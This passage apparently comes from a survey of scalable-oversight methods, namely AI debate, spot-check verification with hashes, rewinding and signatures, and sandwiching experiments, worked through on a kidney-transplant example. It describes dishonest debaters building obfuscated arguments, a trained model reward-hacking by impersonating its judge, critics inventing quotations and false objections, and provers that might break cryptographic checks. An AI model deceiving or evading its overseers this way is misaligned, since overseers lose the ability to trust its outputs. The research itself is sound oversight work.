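Older theorems show how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but the main ones fail when the computation can query a black box such as human judgment. Having two provers compete avoids this problem, as do some single-prover protocols that put extra conditions on the deliberation.

The verifier can avoid reading the 88,573 answers by using cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe an earlier use of it in experiments with human debaters, some of whom made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. For AI debates, they propose saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the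 argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for random answers. The prover states a probability, for example that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the critic objects, the verifier asks many people and compares the share who agree. This version requires that small changes in individual answers can't add up to a large change in the verdict. If two groups of people differ by at most δ in the probability of saying yes to any question, the probability of a final yes may differ by less than

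K × δ

The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is well below √T, which is about 298 if every judgment in the kidney tree counts as one step. The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgment, because it must estimate a probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem is useful for showing how the work grows as the deliberation gets longer, but the hospital couldn't use it to plan how many judgments to collect.

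Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the verifier has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

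For a circuit with a million gates, the verifier reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute, one bit for its value and two for its inputs, or 23 in all. No protocol can do much better, since the verifier must read at least about log₂(n) bits for a function that depends on all n input bits, and letting it make random choices hardly helps. More generally, reading a logarithmic number of bits is provably enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

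This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and also that everyone knows the circuit. The paper leaves open how many bits the verifier needs when some steps are queries to human judgment. Counting bits also understates the time those judgments take. Reading the 17 bits that locate a step in the kidney tree takes almost no time, but answering the question at that step takes 15 minutes.

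### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A language model can easily write out 88,573 answers. A tree with 20 levels instead of ten would have about 5.2 billion, and longer deliberations soon become impossible to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a deliberation can be too long to write down even when the model's own reasoning is short, because the version a person could check step by step may be far longer.

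The alternative is to write out only the part in dispute. The prover gives the verdict and the three answers below it, the critic picks one of the three, the prover gives the three answers below that, and so on. In the 20-level tree, the prover then writes 61 answers. But in every round the critic now has to identify which of the three answers is wrong before it has seen the answers below them.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, to illustrate the difficulty. A quick test proves it has prime factors but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false, but identifying the false one every time would amount to factoring the number. In what Barnes and Christiano call an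 obfuscated argument, both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

They don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. They worried more about what they saw when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build such an argument for every problem they had been studying. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. But each one sounds reasonable, and the false ones can be used to prove almost anything.

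The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Two honest arguments about the physics problems already had about 30 steps each when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. The largest disagreement about any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%. A dishonest critic can say that a sound argument of this kind contains a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest critic would say about an obfuscated argument.

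If the critic has to guess among three choices in each of ten rounds, it reaches a single flawed judgment at the bottom of the kidney tree once in 59,049 debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be relied on for arguments that are either small enough for a random search to find the flaw or robust enough that only many flaws together could make them wrong. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

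### Making the critic state its uncertainty

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the mistake. The critic gives probabilities instead, which is why they call it an estimator, though it has a different job from the model that guesses the panel's verdicts. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
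2. The critic gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover gains if the critic's new probabilities disagree with its earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the critic's probabilities.

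Suppose that the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The critic can recognize that exactly one is false and assign each a 1% chance of being false, which is consistent with its estimate that the main claim is false. The prover must then name a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong. Because it doesn't know which subclaim is false, it will most likely choose a true one, to which the critic gave a 99% chance of being true, and get almost no reward. The prover therefore no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument, because it would have to know where the flaw is.

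The general proof shows that for any fixed prover strategy, there is a critic whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. That critic needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The increase includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so arguments have to split into only a few parts at a time. The proof's construction uses the true answers at every step, so it isn't a practical way to build the critic, and training has to find it by other means.

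An honest prover faces a new difficulty, because a dishonest critic can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to be true, a 1% doubt about each can be enough to reject it. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most

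ρ × ε

of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose a claim depends on whether most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one mistake among the 50 overturns it, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims to hold, ρ is 100.

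The condition excludes many correct arguments. A mathematical proof or a calculation usually fails if any step is wrong, and one changed vote can reverse a close result. If a prover can find only arguments like these for a true claim, it loses, even when both models correctly judge the claim to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and use the protocol for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, since the limit on its reward doesn't depend on stability.

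The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The corrected result describes an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the critic then adapts to it. In this equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly, provided that it can correctly answer its own subclaims and its arguments are stable. The paper recommends approximating this equilibrium in practice by updating the critic several times for each update to the prover.

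### Choosing the next step at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. From the structure of the argument, the critic calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on the ones that matter most, and the debate continues there until it reaches a question for a person to answer.

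The critic doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If two-thirds of the studies supposedly support a claim and the majority is really against it, then at least a quarter of the supposed supporters are wrong, and a random pick among them finds an error at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, a single run exposes a false verdict with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ

Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching an error. The next table shows this for a ten-level tree of yes-or-no questions with three subquestions each. A person spends 15 minutes on the question at the end of each debate.

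| How each answer follows from the three below | ρ | Minimum chance that one run exposes a false verdict | Runs for a 95% chance | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must be "yes" | 3 | 1 in 59,049 | About 177,000 | 44,000 hours |
| Majority, with a vote of two to one | 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 767 hours |
| Majority, with all three agreeing | 1.5 | 1 in 58 | 172 | 43 hours |

In the first row, checking the verdict takes longer than the 22,000 hours needed to run the whole tree. In the last row, it takes about as long as one panel review. The designer of a deliberation can therefore make it much faster to check by having each conclusion draw on several independent lines of evidence.

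Li and colleagues improve on the prover-estimator protocol in two main ways. First, their guarantee holds for each question. The earlier guarantee holds only on average, so a prover could still be wrong about a small share of questions. Second, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which makes the equilibrium easier to train toward than one in which the critic must adapt to a particular prover.

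They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box and the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. Finding a false verdict then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. That count includes the critic's own predictions of human answers, so a capable critic could do most of the searching and ask a person less often. To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works.

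The protocol requires everyone to agree beforehand on a simple rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. But people in the original kidney tree combine the answers however they see fit, and no one can calculate ρ for a surgeon's overall impression.

### What happened when people and models tried it

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues had two debaters reveal a few pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

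Results with text were more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies from 2024. Akbir Khan's team found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. When Zachary Kenton's team gave the debaters and the judge the same information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Samuel Arnesen's team trained debaters by having them debate each other and found that judges became more accurate.

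Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one assigned answer, their accuracy showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of people voted, with some votes weighted more heavily, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

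Models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that the debaters knew little that the judges didn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate between untrained models helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

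None of those models had been trained to win the debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and the judge rewarded those it rated correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rated the solution less likely to be correct. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

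The baseline soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so avoiding the later fall matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

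The critic also learned bad habits. With no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long criticism, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

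Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by another team, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections. Both experiments used mathematics. A judge may find it much harder to recognize a misleading argument about a transplant rule, because there is no single right answer to check it against.

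### A critic that can keep up, and a judge who is right by definition

All these protocols depend on the second model, the critic. The person checks only the parts the critic points to, so if the critic misses a mistake, the verdict is accepted. Doubly-efficient debate requires an honest debater to predict human judgments very accurately, and prover-estimator debate requires a critic with more computation than the prover. Li and colleagues require less of the critic, but it must still choose at random as the protocol prescribes. Two copies of one model are equally capable, but they are likely to miss the same mistakes.

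The theorems also describe debaters that play close to their best, which training may not produce. Irving and colleagues warn that two models could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to the first one that reappears. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment stopped improving fairly early in training. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true answer, it learned slowly, even though a separate test showed it could learn to recognize correct solutions.

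Finally, the theorems treat the person's answer to a single question as correct by definition. Suppose everyone given only 15 minutes trusts an outdated test for organ rejection. The prover predicts their answers accurately, the critic finds no step where a person would disagree, and the debate confirms the verdict the tree would have produced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can work when human judgment is wrong about some of the questions. A stable argument can still reach the right conclusion despite a few scattered errors, but not when one error affects every answer about rejection. The hospital would have to correct the specification itself by giving people more time or better information about the test.

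## Checking the claim with one model and random spot checks

Debate needs a second model that can and will expose the first one's mistakes. A developer who isn't sure they have one must check the claim with a single model, called the prover. In the kidney example, the prover outputs the claim that the ten-level tree would give Draft B 35%. The verifier, a program that the hospital controls, then sends a few questions to people and accepts or rejects the claim.

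### Why one false answer can be enough

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box such as human judgment, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*.

Suppose the tree approves Draft B only if all 88,573 people in it report no serious problem, and exactly one of them would report a problem. A dishonest prover predicts everyone else's answer correctly and gives a false answer for that person. Every step of the record looks right. The other answers don't reveal the false one, so the only way to expose it is to ask a person that question.

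If the verifier checks 1,000 answers at random, it has a 1.1% chance of picking the false one. For a 95% chance, it would have to check 84,145 answers, which would take about 21,000 hours. The proof holds even if the verifier questions the prover at length or the prover has limited computing power. It doesn't apply to debate, because the second model names the question to check.

### Fixing the answers before the checks

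Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by requiring the deliberation to be robust. A robust deliberation reaches the same conclusion even if someone changes up to a stated small fraction, ε, of the judgments in it. Changing an early answer may lead people to ask different questions later, so the definition counts a later answer as changed only if it is wrong for the question people would then be asking.

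If a robust deliberation would really reject Draft B, any record that approves it must contain more than a fraction ε of false answers. A random sample is then likely to include one. The simplest of the published protocols has four steps:

1. The prover works out every question and answer in the deliberation and sends the verifier a short code computed from the whole list.
2. The prover shows that it has a list that matches the code and leads to the claimed verdict.
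3. The verifier picks positions in the list at random, and the prover reveals the questions and answers there.
4. People answer those questions. The verifier accepts the verdict if their answers all match the prover's.

The code comes from a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same string. The prover hashes each answer, then hashes the results in pairs until only one string, the code, is left. To show later that an answer was on the list, it supplies one extra string for each round of pairing, or 17 strings for the kidney tree. The prover must send the code before it learns which positions the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could give true answers at those positions and false ones elsewhere.

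Step 2 uses an older cryptographic method that lets the verifier confirm the calculation without reading the list. This works because the calculation involves no human judgment once the answers are on the list.

If at least 1% of the answers must be false to support a wrong verdict, the chance that n random checks all miss them is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 299.

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Human time at 15 minutes each |
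|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the deliberation. A 20-level tree with 5.2 billion answers would also need 299 checks if it had the same robustness.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for fragile deliberations, but it works only if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a claimed polynomial that is wrong anywhere is wrong almost everywhere, and one random check is enough. The random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question, so a surgeon couldn't answer it, although a formula can extend a database to such points.

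Chen and colleagues haven't tested either protocol in practice, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust. The verifier also needs a description of the procedure it is checking. The hospital has one because it wrote the tree's rules, but a developer has none if it can't say how people should approach a task.

### Secret checks and signed answers

A hospital might prefer a written proof it could pass to an auditor. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, construct such proofs, which the prover can also update as a deliberation continues. The verifier can't announce spot checks during a conversation, since there isn't one. It must choose them beforehand and hide them in a secret key, because a prover that knew the choices could falsify all the other answers.

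So only someone with the key can check the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai show that this restriction is hard to avoid. Even if the deliberation is a simple majority vote, no general proof system with short public settings lets anyone check the proof by a fixed procedure that needs only a few human answers. They also point out that a robust final verdict doesn't guarantee robust conclusions along the way. The panel's opinion after 300 years might depend on a single answer even if its opinion after a thousand years doesn't.

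Digital signatures remove both problems. Each person signs their answer, and the prover shows that it has a valid signature for every answer it used. The prover would have to forge a signature to change even one answer, so the deliberation doesn't need to be robust and nobody has to answer a question twice. But only a person who has answered can sign, so the hospital could certify a 40-hour review that took place, but not a 22,000-hour tree that nobody ran. A trusted machine could sign a model's predictions of what people would say, and the proof would then be about the predictions.

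Signatures also help keep records confidential. A person who checks an answer about a patient has to see the patient details in the original question. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a single prover can't, in general, convince a verifier of a claim that depends on a black box while keeping the underlying data secret, even if the verifier has plenty of time. The same is true of debate. If the black box signs its answers, the prover can convince the verifier and keep the data secret.

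### Restoring the model's earlier state

Unlike most untrusted provers, an AI model can run on the verifier's own computer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The verifier saves the model's complete state once the model has fixed its answers. It asks for one answer, then restores the saved state before asking for another, so the model has no memory of the earlier questions.

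If the verifier asks for answer 512 and then for answer 70,001, a model that remembers the first request could adjust its second reply to fit. Restoring the model to its saved state before each request prevents this, because each reply then depends only on that state and the new request. The model's replies to all possible requests therefore amount to a fixed list, even if it never writes the list out, and the hash codes are no longer necessary. Cross-examination in debate similarly involves questioning a saved copy of a debater.

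The verifier must still confirm that the verdict follows from the answers. The model therefore encodes the answers and every step of the calculation with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places. The verifier can then detect an invalid record by reading a few parts of it.

Let S be the number of steps in the calculation, including the questions to people, and let n and m be the lengths of the input and output. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the costs are:

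| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the verifier, once for each procedure | n + m + S |
| The prover's work on each case | n + m + S + 1/ε |
| The verifier's work on each case | n + m + 1/ε |
| Answers from people | 1/ε |

One run accepts a wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3, and three runs lower this bound to 1/27. If ε is 1%, each run uses 180 human answers. In Chen and colleagues' version without cryptography, the verifier's work grows with the size of the deliberation, and the number of human answers grows with the number of levels.

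The table leaves out the work of saving and restoring the model, which involves copying its whole state each time. The guarantee fails if the model can keep information anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as in a file or another program. The verifier therefore has to isolate the model completely while it answers.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. They replaced the person with a classifier that uses only six pixels of an image, the same kind that Irving and colleagues used in their debate experiment. The deliberation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2²⁶).

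The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 answers from the classifier at every size, and about 76 at most sizes. The number stayed level because the votes were about equally robust at every size. A typical vote could withstand changes to about 31% of the answers, so 76 or 77 checks reduced the chance of missing a false majority to about one in two trillion. With 67 million sets, the verifier took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. Direct counting was unusually fast here because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance.

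The researchers chose 50 images on which the smallest vote was correct and could withstand changes to at least an eighth of the answers. They acknowledge that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority by asking the classifier about roughly the same number of random sets. The protocol is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers, as in the kidney tree, but the experiment didn't include such a case.

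### Assumptions that a model might break

The rewinding protocol works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The protocol with hash codes fails if the prover can find two lists with the same code, and nobody has proved that this is hard. Guan and colleagues argue that such assumptions are becoming less secure as AI systems make discoveries in mathematics. This matters more here than in most uses of cryptography because the prover may be one of the systems best able to find a weakness.

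Their main example is the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that solving a satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Solving such a problem means determining whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

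The refutation doesn't break the hash functions. The new algorithms take less than exponential time, but they may still take more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. They also concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, whereas cryptography relies on typical cases of a fixed size being hard. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

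The methods behind the refutation may still weaken other assumptions. Goldwasser and Kalai rely on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack on some versions of this problem from the new results. In the simplest case, with n secret bits, the exponent of the attack's running time grows like n / √(log n) instead of n.

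Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs for robust deliberations require the problem to resist attacks that take sub-exponential time. This usually means that every attack takes longer than 2 to the power nᶜ, for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Smart's attack takes longer than that for any such c once n is large, so it is consistent with the assumption. It is also faster than existing attacks only at sizes far beyond practical use. A developer can therefore keep using these systems for now, but has less reason than before to treat a long-standing hardness assumption as permanent. Rewinding avoids the mathematical risk but depends on the model being isolated, which the developer's engineers can at least test.

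### Whether people's deliberations are robust

The kidney tree isn't robust. One person at the top reads three answers and gives the verdict, so a prover can change the verdict by falsifying only that person's answer. That is one of 88,573 answers, and 299 random checks would find it about once in 296 attempts. If the hospital also checked the top answer every time, the prover could falsify the answers one level down instead. The person checking the top would read them and honestly reach the wrong verdict.

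Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when the black box is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few changed answers would reverse isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is a good reason to distrust a fragile verdict, but it doesn't show that real deliberations are robust or that redundancy will always make them so.

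Having the same number of people answer every question doesn't help. If 101 people answer each question in the tree, the prover can reverse the verdict by falsifying 51 answers to the top question. The tree now has about 8.9 million answers, so the false share is even smaller than before. Varying the number of people per question doesn't help either if too many questions are decisive. If any one of 1,000 questions could reverse the verdict, the smallest of those 1,000 groups gives at most a thousandth of all the answers, and the prover can succeed by falsifying only that group's answers.

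Redundancy works better if it is concentrated near the top and each group follows the majority of the three answers below it. Suppose 1,024 people answer the top question, 512 answer each of the three questions below it, and the number keeps halving at each level until one person answers each question at the bottom. If everyone would give the same answer, the prover has to falsify at least 512 of the 175,099 answers, or 0.29%, to reverse the verdict. About 1,020 checks, which take 255 hours of human time, therefore give a 95% chance of finding a false answer. The extra people add only computing time, since nobody runs the tree and the model just predicts more answers.

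A few false answers can flip a close vote however many people take part, but the hospital can guard against this by accepting only clear majorities. If the prover's record shows 600 of the 1,000 in favour when most are actually against, more than 100 of the answers must be false. The hospital doesn't need to know the true margin for this to work, but it gets no verdict on questions that divide people evenly.

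### An objection that only one person notices

A moral argument can be decisive even if only one person thinks of it. Suppose one worker in the tree notices that the credit for waiting time mostly helps patients whose doctors put them on the list early, and everyone who hears this turns against Draft B. A dishonest prover can report that this worker noticed nothing. That falsifies a single answer, which the random checks will almost certainly miss.

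If the hospital has many people do this worker's job and takes the majority answer, the deliberation becomes more robust by discarding the worker's discovery, since most of the others would have noticed nothing. The hospital can do better by separating the search for objections from the decision about them. It could specify that 1,000 people look for objections and another 1,000 vote on each one found.

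If 50 of the first 1,000 people would raise the point about waiting lists, the prover has to falsify all 50 of their answers or about half of the votes. Fifty false answers out of 2,000 is 2.5%, so 119 random checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. Inventing an objection doesn't help the prover unless it also falsifies the vote. But if only one person in 1,000 would think of the point, one false answer is again enough to hide it.

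These repairs change the idealized judgment. In the original tree, the person at the top could benefit from anything a single worker noticed. After the repairs, the hospital can be confident only about objections that a fair number of people would raise and most would accept. This may be a better target for a transplant rule, because a lone objection is often mistaken, but it is a worse one if the right answer depends on an insight few people would have. The spot checks wouldn't reveal this specification error, since the prover would be reporting everyone's answers correctly.

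Like Li and colleagues' debate protocol, the repairs need a fixed rule for combining answers. Following the majority makes sense only if the three replies answer the same question, or at least provide independent evidence about it.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

Like the debate theorems, Chen and colleagues' protocols treat a person's answer as correct by definition. But a surgeon doing a spot check may be tired or misread the question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a setup in which a person reviews a single model's claim through a series of small checks and may get any of them wrong.

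Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it properly, and let c be the lowest chance that they do it properly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

The paper's example is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks one, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the organizer does each check properly 90% of the time, the bound on a false claim's chance of passing one check is 0.991. The chance that a false claim would pass every check falls below 5% after 332 checks. An organizer who made no mistakes would need 299, so the mistakes add only 33 checks.

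Mistakes do much more harm when the schedule is correct. The protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, so a correct schedule is rejected if the organizer wrongly fails even one. If the organizer wrongly failed 10% of checks, a correct schedule would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting through 332 of them. To accept correct schedules at least 80% of the time, the organizer could wrongly fail no more than about one check in 1,340. The review therefore needs enough checks to limit false acceptance but few enough to limit false rejection. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no length is acceptable.

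Following up on suspicions can lengthen a review further, because only the random checks have a guaranteed chance of finding a problem. If the organizer chooses checks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows the conversation, the required number of passed checks rises from 332 to 1,663. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed random checks. On hard exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers without change, and only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair did better, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

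Making each check stronger is more useful. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a reviewer can multiply all three by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the error is. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five such tests meet their targets, but one attempt to redo the whole multiplication doesn't. No people took part, so they assumed how often people would make mistakes on each task.

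The hospital could also tolerate a few failed checks. Suppose people would disagree with at least 10% of the prover's answers if the verdict were wrong and with 1% if it were right. The hospital could check 61 answers and accept the verdict if people disagreed with no more than two. It would then accept a wrong verdict less than 5% of the time and a right one about 98% of the time.

This works only if a wrong verdict requires many more false answers than the disagreements that would occur anyway. In Keswani and colleagues' study, participants changed their answers about the same kidney patients 6–20% of the time. A prover that predicted everyone's first answer perfectly would fail a similar share of checks, and an extra 1% of deliberately false answers would be hard to detect among those failures. For questions like these, the hospital would need either a deliberation whose verdict would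 stay correct even if well over a fifth of the answers were false, or several people to carry out each check.

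## Measuring how far the approximation falls short

Debate and spot checks compare a claim with the answers people would give inside a written-out deliberation. The hospital's estimator reads two drafts and outputs 74% without writing out a deliberation, so the hospital has no deliberation to check when it judges that figure. Several tests can help, but each misses some kind of error. It makes sense to start with a comparison that any useful estimator must pass.

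### Verdicts held back from training

The hospital can keep some of the panel's 40-hour verdicts out of the training data and compare them with the estimator's predictions. If the hospital chooses these cases at random, as in counterfactual oversight, the estimator's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all cases.

Part of that error comes from differences between panels. Suppose the estimator's average squared error is 144, a typical miss of 12 points. A second panel of the same kind separately judges some of the pairs of drafts, and the average squared difference between the two panels' verdicts is 196. Each panel contributes half of this, so 98 of the estimator's 144 is variation between panels. The remaining 46 corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 points from the average verdict of such panels. Better training can reduce only this part.

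Keswani and colleagues saw the effect of such variation when they trained models on people's repeated choices between kidney patients. Error rates were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and decision rules shifted between sessions than for people whose answers and rules stayed stable. Error rates for the first group also rose over time, so held-back verdicts can go out of date and the hospital needs fresh ones.

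Even a perfect score would reveal nothing about the extrapolation gap, because every verdict in the test comes from a 40-hour review.

### Questions that experts can already answer

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test now known as sandwiching. It uses a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts do not take part until the end, when they grade the results. In the hospital, administrators could spend an afternoon on each pair of drafts with a model's help, and the 40-hour panel could serve as the experts. The difference between the two groups' verdicts resembles the extrapolation gap, but the hospital can measure it.

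In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial with a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group of people answered specialist exam questions. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories with a five-minute limit, which wasn't enough time to read them.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
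| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but their best result was 12 points below the experts on the exam questions and about 8 points below on the stories. The trial was also easier than real oversight. Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after each question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They left out the best performer in each group, because those two people had beaten the model unaided. When the four voters reported the highest confidence the scale allowed, they were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions.

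In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and agreed with the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

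Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer, about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55% of the time before talking to a model and 71% afterwards. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it. Showing people arguments for both answers didn't raise accuracy overall, though it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online grew more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

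These experiments used models that are now old. Carro and colleagues used a newer model for their debates, but afterwards people still did only somewhat better than guessing between the two answers. On a question related to the debated one, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

A developer also wants to know how oversight will work on models too strong for any expert to check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approached this by measuring how results change with ability. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. With ratings G for the overseer and H for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

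1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

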